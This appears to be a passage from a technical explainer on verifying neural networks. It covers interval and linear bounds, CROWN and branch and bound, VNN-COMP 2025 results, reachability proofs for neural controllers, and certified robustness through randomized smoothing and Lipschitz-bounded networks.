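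A verifier whose bounds are always true is sound, because it never accepts a false property. Interval arithmetic is sound but not complete, since it can fail to decide a property however long it runs. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) introduced ReluVal, a verifier with two remedies, one of which is to carry formulas forward instead of numbers. In the paper's example, the output is a steering angle, (2x + 3y) − (x + y), that must not exceed 20, with x between 4 and 6 and y between 1 and 5. Plain intervals give a range of 0 to 22. Simplifying the formula to x + 2y first gives 6 to 16, which proves the property.

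The other remedy is to cut the input region into smaller boxes and bound each one separately. For the two-input network, six boxes are enough. In the box where x1 is at most 0.5, s is at most 1.5, and so is y. The same limits hold in the box where x1 is at least 0.5 and x2 is at most 0.5. That leaves the quarter of the square where both inputs are at least 0.5, and cutting it into four equal boxes gives an upper limit of 1.5 on y in each.

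With enough cuts, the error of the intervals becomes as small as desired. But halving the range of each of d inputs produces 2^d boxes, which is 32 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and about 10^236 for a digit image with 784 pixels. Splitting the inputs therefore works best for networks with few inputs.

### Linear bounds with adjustable slopes

A method called CROWN keeps track of the shared dependence on s by bounding each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

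α × z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u × (z − l) / (u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin and stays on or below the graph whatever α is.

CROWN starts at the output and substitutes backwards until only the inputs remain. In y = h1 − h2, a small h2 makes y large, so an upper bound on y needs the lower line for h2, which is h2 ≥ α(s − 1). Since h1 = s,

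y ≤ s − α(s − 1) = (1 − α)s + α

The right-hand side is largest at s = 2, where it equals 2 − α. A slope of α = 0 gives y ≤ 2, which is no better than the interval bound, while α = 1 gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property. Any slope of at least 0.5 would also prove it. The upper line bounds y from below, because h2 ≤ s/2 implies y ≥ s/2 ≥ 0. Together the lines give the exact range of y, from 0 to 1.

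A large network has one slope for each undecided unit, and the best values aren't known in advance. The extension α-CROWN finds good slopes by following gradients. Here the bound 2 − α falls as α rises, so following the gradient moves α towards 1. *Fast and Complete* (2020) combined this kind of tightening with case splitting on parallel hardware, and reported running up to five times as fast as the best earlier verifiers.

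α-CROWN partly answers the claim that deep learning adds no tools for bounding risk. It uses gradients to search for a good proof, and gradients and parallel hardware make the method practical. The guarantee comes from an inequality that holds for every slope between 0 and 1, so stopping the search early loosens the bound but leaves it true. An attacker who uses gradients to search for a bad input, by contrast, may miss one by stopping too early.

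Adjusting the slopes isn't always enough. Suppose the network had another unit, h3 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and the property was h2 + h3 ≤ 1.2. The true maximum is 1, and intervals give 2. Both units need their upper lines this time, which have no adjustable slope:

h2 + h3 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 = x1 + 0.5 ≤ 1.5

Each line is the best possible for its own unit, but the two units can't both reach their worst case on the same input, so bounding them separately gives too high a maximum. Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. Bounding both units together avoids it. Here, h2 + h3 ≤ x1 holds for every allowed input and gives the exact maximum of 1. Finding such joint bounds takes a lot of computation in a large network, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) computes them only for a few selected units. In its tests on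 digit-reading networks, this let the verifier Marabou solve 49% more problems.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines quickly computed bounds with case splitting. The verifier first bounds the output over the whole region and stops if this bound proves the property. Otherwise, it picks an undecided unit, splits the problem into an active and an inactive case, and bounds each one. It drops each case where the bound proves the property and keeps splitting the others. It reports SAT as soon as it finds a counterexample, or UNSAT if no cases remain.

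For the property h2 + h3 ≤ 1.2, the search could go like this.

| States fixed so far | Upper bound on h2 + h3 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | Split on h2 |
| h2 inactive | 1 | Proved |
| h2 active | 1.5 | Split on h3 |
| h2 active, h3 inactive | 1 | Proved |
| h2 active, h3 active | 1 | Proved |

The search checks three cases instead of four, because the state of h3 doesn't matter once h2 is inactive. In a large network, dropping one case early can remove billions of combinations.

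Proving the original property, y ≤ 1.5, requires only two cases, split on the sign of s − 1. If s ≥ 1, then y = 1. If s ≤ 1, then y = s, so y is again at most 1. But CROWN on its own ignores the constraint s ≤ 1 in the second case and maximises s over the whole original square, which gives a bound of 2. Older verifiers included the constraint by solving a linear program for each case, which is slow.

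Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, put the information into the bound itself. Because 1 − s is never negative in this case, adding a nonnegative multiple of it can only raise the right-hand side:

y ≤ s + β(1 − s), for any β ≥ 0

With β = 0, the right-hand side has a maximum of 2 over the square, so y ≤ 2. With β = 1, it is 1 everywhere, so y ≤ 1. Any nonnegative β gives a true bound, so the verifier can adjust β by gradients, as it does α. Wang and colleagues report that this made branch and bound up to a thousand times faster than with linear programs. Part of the speedup comes from bounding thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor.

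Verifiers can also reuse results from earlier problems. If a combination of active and inactive units is impossible for one input region, it is impossible for any smaller region inside it. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store such combinations and reuse them on related problems, which speeds up verification by a factor of up to 1.9.

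These techniques still take exponential time in the worst case, but they can be much faster in practice. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports that better linear bounds made some ACAS Xu proofs up to 5,000 times faster than with Reluplex.

### Checking the verifier's answer

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. An UNSAT answer is harder to check, and a wrong one is more dangerous.

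Computers round numbers, which can make a bound slightly wrong. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error as Reluplex ran and corrected it when it grew too large, but they acknowledged that this doesn't guarantee soundness. ReluVal's developers later found that Reluplex had reported false counterexamples for two ACAS Xu networks. ReluVal always rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so rounding can loosen its bounds but not make them false.

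Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) therefore want a verifier to write out a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. For the two-input network, the proof is one line: h2 ≥ s − 1, so y ≤ s − (s − 1) = 1. For a large network, the proof has to record every case split, and its size can grow exponentially with the number of units. Elboher and colleagues propose proving the property for a smaller network, and also proving that the smaller network's possible outputs include all those of the original.

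### Why bounds loosen with depth and width

Interval bounds get looser with every layer, because the calculation treats each layer's inputs as unrelated. Suppose a layer turns two numbers, x1 and x2, into their sum and their difference. If both inputs lie in [−1, 1], both outputs lie in [−2, 2]. A second layer of the same kind adds the sum to the difference, which gives (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2 × x1. This also lies in [−2, 2], but the interval bounds are [−4, 4]. After ten such layers, the true range is [−32, 32] and the interval bounds are [−1,024, 1,024].

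Vorobyov and Ilyushin's general rule is that after k layers, interval widths grow roughly like ρ^k, where ρ is the spectral radius (the size of the largest eigenvalue) of the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. Removing the signs makes ρ large because positive and negative terms can no longer cancel. ρ also grows with the number of units per layer. If every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, ρ is 10 with 100 units per layer and 40 with 400.

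Linear bounds avoid this problem in layers without ReLUs, because substitution keeps the cancellations. But every undecided ReLU adds error, and wider limits on its input make the error larger. The maximum gap between the upper line and the true function is 0.5 when the limits are −1 and 1, and 5 when they are −10 and 10. Loose limits in one layer therefore produce looser lines, which loosen the limits in the next layer. They also leave more units undecided, which creates more cases to split. For example, a unit whose true range is 1 to 3 looks undecided if its computed range is −1 to 5.

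To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's limits inside the network with interval limits, then compared the final bounds with those of ordinary CROWN. For a digit-reading network with layers of 256 units, the largest difference was less than a millionth with two layers, about 6 with four, and about 790 with six. All the bounds were still true, but a bound that is off by hundreds is unlikely to prove anything useful.

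### What a timeout means

A timeout means the verifier ran out of time before proving the property or finding a counterexample. Apart from rounding errors, branch and bound and the exact methods always reach an answer on a ReLU network if they have unlimited time. But as Tjeng and colleagues note, a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and leaves some properties undecided.

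A timeout often reflects the verifier or its time budget more than the network. Reluplex failed to determine whether one ACAS Xu network ever advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. In the comparison published with ReluVal, it had still not finished after a day, while ReluVal took about two and a half hours. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) limited each of 186 ACAS Xu problems to 116 seconds so that the whole set would fit into six hours, although the original proofs had taken from seconds to days.

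A verifier can also time out on a true property because the property holds only narrowly. In the two-input network, interval bounds with input splitting prove y ≤ 1.5 with six boxes, but they need at least 160 boxes to prove y ≤ 1.1 and almost 20,000 to prove y ≤ 1.01. Counting timeouts as failures of the network is therefore a mistake, but counting them as successes is worse, since a counterexample may lie in the part of the input region that the verifier hadn't reached.

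A verifier that times out can still bound the probability of a violation. Suppose it had proved the property on only the first two of the six boxes when time ran out. The remaining region would be the quarter of the square where both inputs are at least 0.5. If D draws inputs evenly from the square, the probability of a violation is at most 25%. Proving the property on three of the remaining four boxes would lower this bound to 6.25%.

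## What verifiers can prove today

ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, is still a standard test for verifiers, though now an easy one. Each of its 45 networks has about 13,000 weights. The usual test set uses ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote. It checks four of them on every network and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three verifiers settled all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. The problems included the question about strong turns that Reluplex never settled. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines adjustable linear bounds with branch and bound, typically took six to nine seconds per problem, about six of them to start up. MathWorks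 now has a tutorial on checking the same properties in its engineering software MATLAB, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

Each of these proofs rules out only one kind of bad advice in one part of the input space, and the ten properties together don't guarantee that the aircraft will avoid each other.

### The 2025 competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. In 2025, eight teams entered and one withdrew during the evaluation. The organisers ran the verifiers on rented machines of equal cost, on 16 regular benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for and nine extended ones with less support. A benchmark is a set of related problems with a total time limit of six hours. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and a timeout earned nothing. The verifier with the most points on each benchmark then scored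 100 and the others scored in proportion, so the highest possible total on the regular track was 1,600.

The regular benchmarks contained 2,699 problems. The last two columns show the number of wrong verdicts under two ways of checking a claimed counterexample. The strict check requires the output to violate the property when the organisers run the network, while the lenient check allows a shortfall of one in a million.

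| Verifier | Score | Problems settled | Errors, strict check | Errors, lenient check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 90% | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 78% | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 69% | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 41% | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 59% | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 53% | 55 | 437 |

The 95% figure depends heavily on the choice of problems. One benchmark of very small sentence classifiers supplies 1,080 of the 2,699 problems. Without that benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled 92%, and all 124 problems it left open concern image classifiers. On the extended benchmarks, it settled 606 of 749 problems, or 81%.

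The people who propose a benchmark also set its time limits and often filter its problems. The α,β-CROWN team, which supplied four of the 16 regular benchmarks, removed every image that plain CROWN could already handle from one image-classifier benchmark, making it harder than a random sample. The competition is therefore weak evidence about the share of all networks that a verifier could handle, though it is good evidence about which methods work better than others. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best methods have converged on linear bounds, branch and bound, and graphics processors.

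### Proved, violated and undecided

A verifier settles a problem by either proving that the property holds or finding a counterexample. The difference matters for bounding risk because only a proof rules out violations. The following results are from α,β-CROWN.

| Networks | Weights | Problems | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
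| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Image classifiers, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN settled 43 of the 45 traffic-sign problems (96%), each time by finding a slightly altered image that the network misread. It did not prove the network robust in any of the 45.

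The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, a well-known image classifier with 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGG-16 problems but failed on 75 problems with transformers of at most 76,000 weights. Some of the VGG-16 problems let only one pixel vary, which leaves most of the network's units in a known state, while others let all 150,528 numbers in the image vary. Several verifiers solved every problem in another benchmark that includes networks with 67 million weights, but those networks have only two inputs and most of their weights are zero.

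How hard a network is to verify also depends on how its function is implemented. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that they compute exactly the same function but have more undecided units. On a mix of original and rewritten problems, α,β-CROWN settled 78%, PyRAT 35% and nnenum 11%.

The size of the region matters even more for tail risk. In the MetaRoom benchmark, networks identify indoor objects while the camera moves or turns slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 94 of the benchmark's 100 problems, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. If D is the distribution of pictures from a moving robot, a proof about one region this small covers almost none of D's probability and doesn't bound the tail risk outside it.

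A few benchmarks cover every input their networks could receive. In the cersyve benchmark, a network acts as a safety certificate for a control system, and the verifier checks whether the certificate is valid everywhere in a bounded state space. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. If the real system stays within that space and follows the assumed dynamics, a proof guarantees that the probability of a violation is zero. These networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 weights.

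### Transformers and text

Today's chatbots run on a type of network called a transformer. Its main component, attention, multiplies together numbers that all depend on the input and passes the results through exponentials. Fixing the state of every ReLU unit therefore no longer leaves a linear program, and a verifier also has to bound the multiplications and exponentials.

The two vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and sort small colour pictures into ten classes, with an accuracy of about 60%. The proposers made them shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard component, because ordinary vision transformers are so hard to verify. For each problem, the verifier must determine whether the network's answer stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. With 100 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN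 proved that the answer stays the same in 125 of 200 problems, PyRAT in 83 and NeuralSAT in 67.

The next competition took place in Lisbon on July 24–25, 2026. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) had announced broadly the same procedures as in previous years. For the vision transformers, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists at least 14 problems on which only one verifier gave an answer, reporting a proof after about one second. On two other problems, the same verifier took about a second to reach the verdict that two others reached in 27 to 55 seconds.

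That would be a large advance if all the proofs are correct. But this benchmark is poor at exposing faulty verifiers. Its proposers removed almost every problem for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that it may therefore not reveal unsound verdicts. In 2025, nobody found a counterexample for any of the 200 problems, so a program that always answered UNSAT would have scored full marks. The new proofs need to be checked with a second verifier, or the original verifier needs to be tested on problems that include violations.

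For text, the closest benchmark is safeNLP. It uses sentences in which people ask a chatbot whether it is human, and medical questions that a chatbot might answer harmfully. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. A small network with 128 ReLU units then decides whether the sentence belongs to the sensitive class. To build each problem, the proposers changed a sentence's characters and words, had another language model paraphrase it, and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box around the resulting points. The verifier must prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

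α,β-CROWN proved this for 433 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647. Neither result carries over neatly to sentences. A new paraphrase may land outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. A counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces. The proofs also leave out Sentence-BERT, which does most of the work of reading. The proposers suggest using verified classifiers of this kind as filters in front of larger systems, a much more modest aim than verifying the larger system itself.

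No network in the 2025 competition generates text. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Angell and colleagues tested for harmful answers, has about 8 billion weights, roughly 100,000 times as many as the larger vision transformer and nearly 60 times as many as VGG-16. Its inputs are also harder to describe. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible 20-token prompts, and they don't form a box of similar prompts around a typical one.

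More hardware removes only some of these obstacles. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divide a verification problem among several graphics processors, so it no longer has to fit in one processor's memory. This helps with large networks but doesn't tighten the bounds.

The language used to write properties also limits what verifiers can prove. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) uses a text format called VNN-LIB, which in 2025 couldn't express conditions that related a network's outputs to its inputs or involved sines and cosines. Two benchmarks worked around this by including part of the property in the network. A January 2026 tutorial announced on the competition's website covered version 2.0 of the format.

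### Networks that steer physical systems

A proof about a single output is of limited use when the network controls something that moves. A neural network autopilot reads the aircraft's state and issues a command, the aircraft responds, and the network reads the new state. A safety proof must show that no sequence of these steps, from any allowed starting point, leads to a collision.

A verifier computes a reachable set, a region that contains every state the system could be in at a given time. The computed region is always somewhat too large, and the next step starts from all of it, including states the real system can never reach. If each step makes the region 1% too wide, the region is 1.6 times as wide as it should be after 50 steps and about 145 times as wide after 500.

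*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 systems of this kind. The controllers are small, with at most about a thousand units and five hidden layers. In one test, a car with adaptive cruise control follows another car that suddenly brakes. All four tools proved that the following car keeps a safe distance, and each tool took between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds. The proofs cover the first five seconds after the braking starts, and initial speeds that vary by only 0.2 metres per second.

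Longer sequences are much harder to verify. In the CartPole system, a cart balances a pole, and the network issues a command every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 steps. CORA proved that the pole settles, but only after shrinking the range of each of the four starting values to 40% of its original width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. If the starting state were equally likely to be anywhere in the original region, the proof would show only that the probability of failure is at most 97.4%.

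The choice of tool made a large difference for the quadrotor, a small aircraft with four propellers. Its six uncertain starting values each range from −0.4 to 0.4. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that the quadrotor reaches the right altitude and stays there. CROWN-Reach cut the region of starting values into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only when each value's range was 100 times narrower, which leaves a trillionth of the volume, although its simulations showed no sign of a fault in the controller.

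No tool proved the full safety property for a spacecraft docking with another. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its reachable set grew out of control. JuliaReach proved safety after halving the range of initial speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety condition, which relates speed to distance by a nonlinear formula. They also compared the results with those from 2025 on the same 12 systems and hardware. Some proofs were faster, including one that took 14 minutes instead of 40, but the list of solved problems had hardly changed.

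Whether a property holds can depend on how the problem models the world around the network. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises a pilot once a second on whether to climb or descend. The property is that the two aircraft never come within 100 feet of each other vertically during ten steps. The pilot has some freedom in how hard to accelerate. From an initial climb rate of −22.5, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the property for a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration, but found a violation for one who always makes the worst choice. From −25.5 and −28.5, the property failed with either pilot.

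In a similar case, three tools proved that a pendulum's controller works when the network issues commands at fixed intervals, as specified. The fourth, immrax, can only model a network that responds continuously, and it found that the same controller misses its target under that model.

Some training methods make a network much easier to verify, although they don't prove anything themselves. For a robot that must avoid an obstacle, the competition includes one controller trained in the ordinary way and another trained on whole sets of states at a time. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second, and JuliaReach could verify only the second.

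### Wrong verdicts

SobolBox made by far the most errors in VNN-COMP 2025 because it is essentially a tester. Without reading the network's weights, it samples points spread evenly over the input region, improves the most promising ones by local search, and reports UNSAT if it finds no violation. Its author describes such a result as high-confidence but unsound.

On the safeNLP sentence classifiers, α,β-CROWN found 647 violations, and SobolBox found 215 of them, about a third. SobolBox declared 816 boxes safe, but 403 of these verdicts were wrong under the lenient check. A search's detection rate is normally unknown, but here we can calculate it from a complete verifier's results. Other search methods could do much better, since attacks that follow gradients through the network use more information.

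The other verifiers are meant to give proofs, but some of their proofs were wrong. Such errors are usually discovered only when a competitor finds a counterexample. The SoundnessBench benchmark tests for them directly with 50 problems, each containing a planted counterexample designed to evade the usual attacks. NeuralSAT wrongly reported 12 of the problems as proved, and CORA 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but the team that developed it also proposed the benchmark.

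The scoring missed some contradictions. On the 200 problems with 100-class image classifiers, NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 29 counterexamples, so they must contradict each other on at least 19 problems. Under the strict check, neither verifier lost points, and NNV got the top score for that benchmark. Under the lenient check, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as errors and its score fell to zero. The errors might come from NNV's statistical method for large networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees, but Kaulen and colleagues do not say whether that method produced these verdicts.

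### Proofs about numbers that computers round

The two checks exist because a verifier would find a counterexample on one machine, and the same input would satisfy the property on another. The organisers had not met this problem in earlier years.

A network with identical weights can give slightly different outputs for the same input on different processors, because they add up the same products in different orders and rounding makes the order matter. Computers usually run networks with 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

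Strictly speaking, the M in the definition of tail risk is then a slightly different function on each machine, while the usual proof is about an ideal network that computes with exact numbers. The verifier may also round its own bounds in the wrong direction. PyRAT, like ReluVal before it, takes care to avoid this. But the network in use may still deviate from the ideal one, and careful rounding inside the verifier doesn't protect against that unless the bounds also allow for how the machine running the network computes.

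A safety margin can account for rounding error. If we can show that rounding never changes the output by more than δ on any machine in use, then proving y ≤ 1.5 − δ for the ideal network guarantees y ≤ 1.5 in practice. The output of the two-input network in the earlier examples never exceeds 1, so it passes easily. When a property only barely holds, however, the stricter version with the margin may be false. The margin δ also tends to grow with the number of operations, and a bound that covers every order of addition may be far larger than any error that occurs in practice.

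Rounding matters mainly when the network's output is very close to the threshold. Typical inputs produce outputs far from it, but the rare inputs that the proof was supposed to cover may not.

The lenient check can penalise a verifier for correctly proving a property that holds only narrowly, because it accepts an input as a counterexample even if the output falls just short of a violation. PyRAT's two errors appear only under this check, and they may be correct proofs.

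### Proofs that another program can check

α,β-CROWN reported 1,493 proofs on the regular benchmarks, and no competitor refuted any of them. As evidence about the verifier, this is a clean run of 1,493 trials, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 500 on its rate of false proofs. Even that is generous, because the problems were not random draws and nobody knows the true answer to most of them.

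A proof moves the problem of rare failures from the network to the verifier. If the only reason to believe an UNSAT verdict is the verifier's record in competitions, the verdict can't support a claim that the risk of failure is one in a billion, however small the network. The verifier is a large program with many settings that runs on graphics processors, and experience with such programs suggests that some errors remain.

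Elboher and colleagues propose that verifiers write out their reasoning for a separate checker. The checker can be short enough for people to read in full or prove correct. A bug in the verifier could then waste time, but it couldn't make a false property pass.

Kaulen and colleagues name such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. The current rules require a working counterexample for each SAT verdict but accept UNSAT verdicts without evidence, even though a safety argument would have to rest on the UNSAT verdicts.

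## Certificates against small changes to an input

For image classifiers, verifiers mostly try to prove that the answer stays the same when a picture changes slightly. On an ordinary network this is slow and often fails. Researchers get around the difficulty by wrapping the network in a procedure whose stability follows from a theorem, or by training the network so that a quick calculation is enough. Either way, the result is a certified radius. A classifier f has certified radius R at an input x if

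f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ at a distance of less than R from x

The distance is usually either ℓ2, the straight-line distance, or ℓ∞, the largest change to any single number in the input. An ℓ2 distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255 each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

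These certificates are a response to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), such changes take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance. A certificate therefore matters most when D includes inputs from people who are trying to cause a failure.

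A certificate guarantees that a network's answer stays the same near x, even if that answer is wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the classifier is right and has a certificate at a given radius. They report it alongside clean accuracy, the share the classifier gets right when the inputs are unchanged.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify x, g adds random noise to many copies of x, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer:

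g(x) = the class that f(x + noise) returns most often

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every number in the input. Let p be a lower bound on the probability that f returns the top class under this noise. If p is above one half, Cohen and colleagues prove that g's answer cannot change within the ℓ2 radius

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

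To see why, suppose there are two classes and f returns class A on 99% of the noisy copies. An attacker who moves x by a distance δ moves the whole cloud of copies with it. How many votes A loses depends on where the other 1% lies. The worst arrangement puts all of it straight ahead in the direction of the move, behind a flat boundary. Cohen and colleagues show that no other arrangement loses votes faster. Since 1% of the copies land beyond the boundary, it must be 2.33 standard deviations from x. After the move it is only 2.33 − δ/σ away, so A's share of the vote is at least

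Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ)

In the example, A keeps at least 91% of the vote after a move of 0.5, 63% after a move of 1, and 50% after a move of 1.16, where the guarantee ends.

The theorem assumes nothing about f, so it applies to networks far too large for a verifier. R is also the largest radius that the vote shares at x alone can guarantee, because for any longer move, some classifier with the same vote shares at x would change its answer.

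### What sampling can certify

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence. If all 100,000 agree, the bound is

p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

and with σ = 0.5, R is about 1.9. This is the reasoning behind the rule of three, with 6.9 in place of 3 because the confidence level is higher. Even a classifier that gave the same answer to every possible input, whose true radius is infinite, would get a certificate of only 1.9. Ten times as many samples would raise it to 2.2, and a billion samples to 2.8.

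The certificate is therefore statistical, with up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) consider this unacceptable for security-critical uses and argue that reducing it takes far more samples. But with the same 100,000 agreeing samples, lowering the allowed chance of error to one in a billion only reduces R from 1.9 to about 1.8.

Computation is a bigger obstacle. In 2019, certifying one picture from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, took 110 seconds. Answering without a certificate is much quicker, but the system still has to take a vote over copies of the picture, and it gives no answer if the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues' classifier gave no answer 12% of the time with 100 copies per picture and 1% of the time with 10,000. An attacker may also be able to prevent an answer by forcing a close vote.

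Smoothing also requires f to recognise very noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on them. Later work first removes the noise with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that errors in the diffusion model's estimate of the noise leave pictures unlike those the classifier was trained on. They searched for the noise that most hurt classification and trained the classifier on the resulting pictures. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, this gave a certified accuracy of 64% on ImageNet, compared with 37% in 2019. But they tested only 100 pictures, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 73%.

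### Training with interval bounds

Interval arithmetic bounds a network's outputs quickly but loosely. Interval-bound training tightens the bounds by changing the network. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes the aim as finding a lower bound on the gap between the correct class's score and each other class's score. If all these lower bounds are above zero, no allowed change to the input can alter the network's answer.

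Suppose that, for all small changes to a picture, the correct class scores between 2 and 3 and its closest rival scores between 1.5 and 2.5. Ordinary training uses the scores for the unchanged picture, perhaps 2.5 and 2, and counts the answer as correct. Interval-bound training uses the correct class's lowest score, 2, and the rival's highest, 2.5, counts this as a mistake, and adjusts the weights until the intervals no longer overlap.

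This makes proofs easier but restricts what the network can learn. Cohen and colleagues write that an earlier form of certified training, which used a different bound, constrained networks so strongly that many of their weights became exactly zero.

All the leading recent methods of certified training are still built on interval bounds, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Some of them also learn from networks that have no certificates. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), a "student" network learns partly by imitating a "teacher" that withstands known attacks. The paper reports gains comparable to the best recent advances, but the method requires extra computation. The student's certificate holds even if the teacher isn't actually robust, because the proof uses only the student's weights.

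These methods usually measure changes in ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual radii are 2/255 and 8/255. The same paper acknowledges that Lipschitz-based methods give the best results at 8/255.

### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving its input by a distance d never moves its output by more than L × d. When a network's list of class scores moves by some distance, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most √2 times that distance. Under ℓ2 distance, this gives a certificate:

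certified radius = (top score − second score) / (√2 × L)

If the top two scores are 3.0 and 2.2 and L = 1, the radius is 0.57. The guarantee involves no sampling and needs only one run of the network.

Every network made of standard layers other than attention has such a constant, but certificates are useful only if it is small. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid value for L, but ten layers with a constant of 2 each give L = 1,024, which makes every certificate about a thousand times smaller than with L = 1. Researchers therefore build networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1, often using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without changing the distances between them. They also train the networks to produce large gaps between scores.

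Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary network with a Lipschitz-bounded one on the same CIFAR-10 picture. The ordinary network's top score was 10.2 above the next highest, but changing the picture by a distance of about 0.07 eliminated that lead. The Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24. A large lead is not evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known.

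For years, such networks were small and performed poorly on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues scaled them up to 2 billion weights by training the orthogonal matrices directly and replacing convolutions, the usual way to combine neighbouring pixels, with simple shifts of the image. The table compares their results with those of Hedayatnia and colleagues. All radii are measured in the ℓ2 norm.

| Data | Method | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
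|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz (LipNeXt) | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz (LipNeXt) | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing with denoising | 0.75 | 75.2% | 54.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing with denoising | 1.0 | 75.2% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz (LipNeXt) | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz (LipNeXt) | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing with denoising | 1.0 | 79% | 64% |
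| ImageNet | Smoothing with denoising | 3.0 | 68% | 29% |

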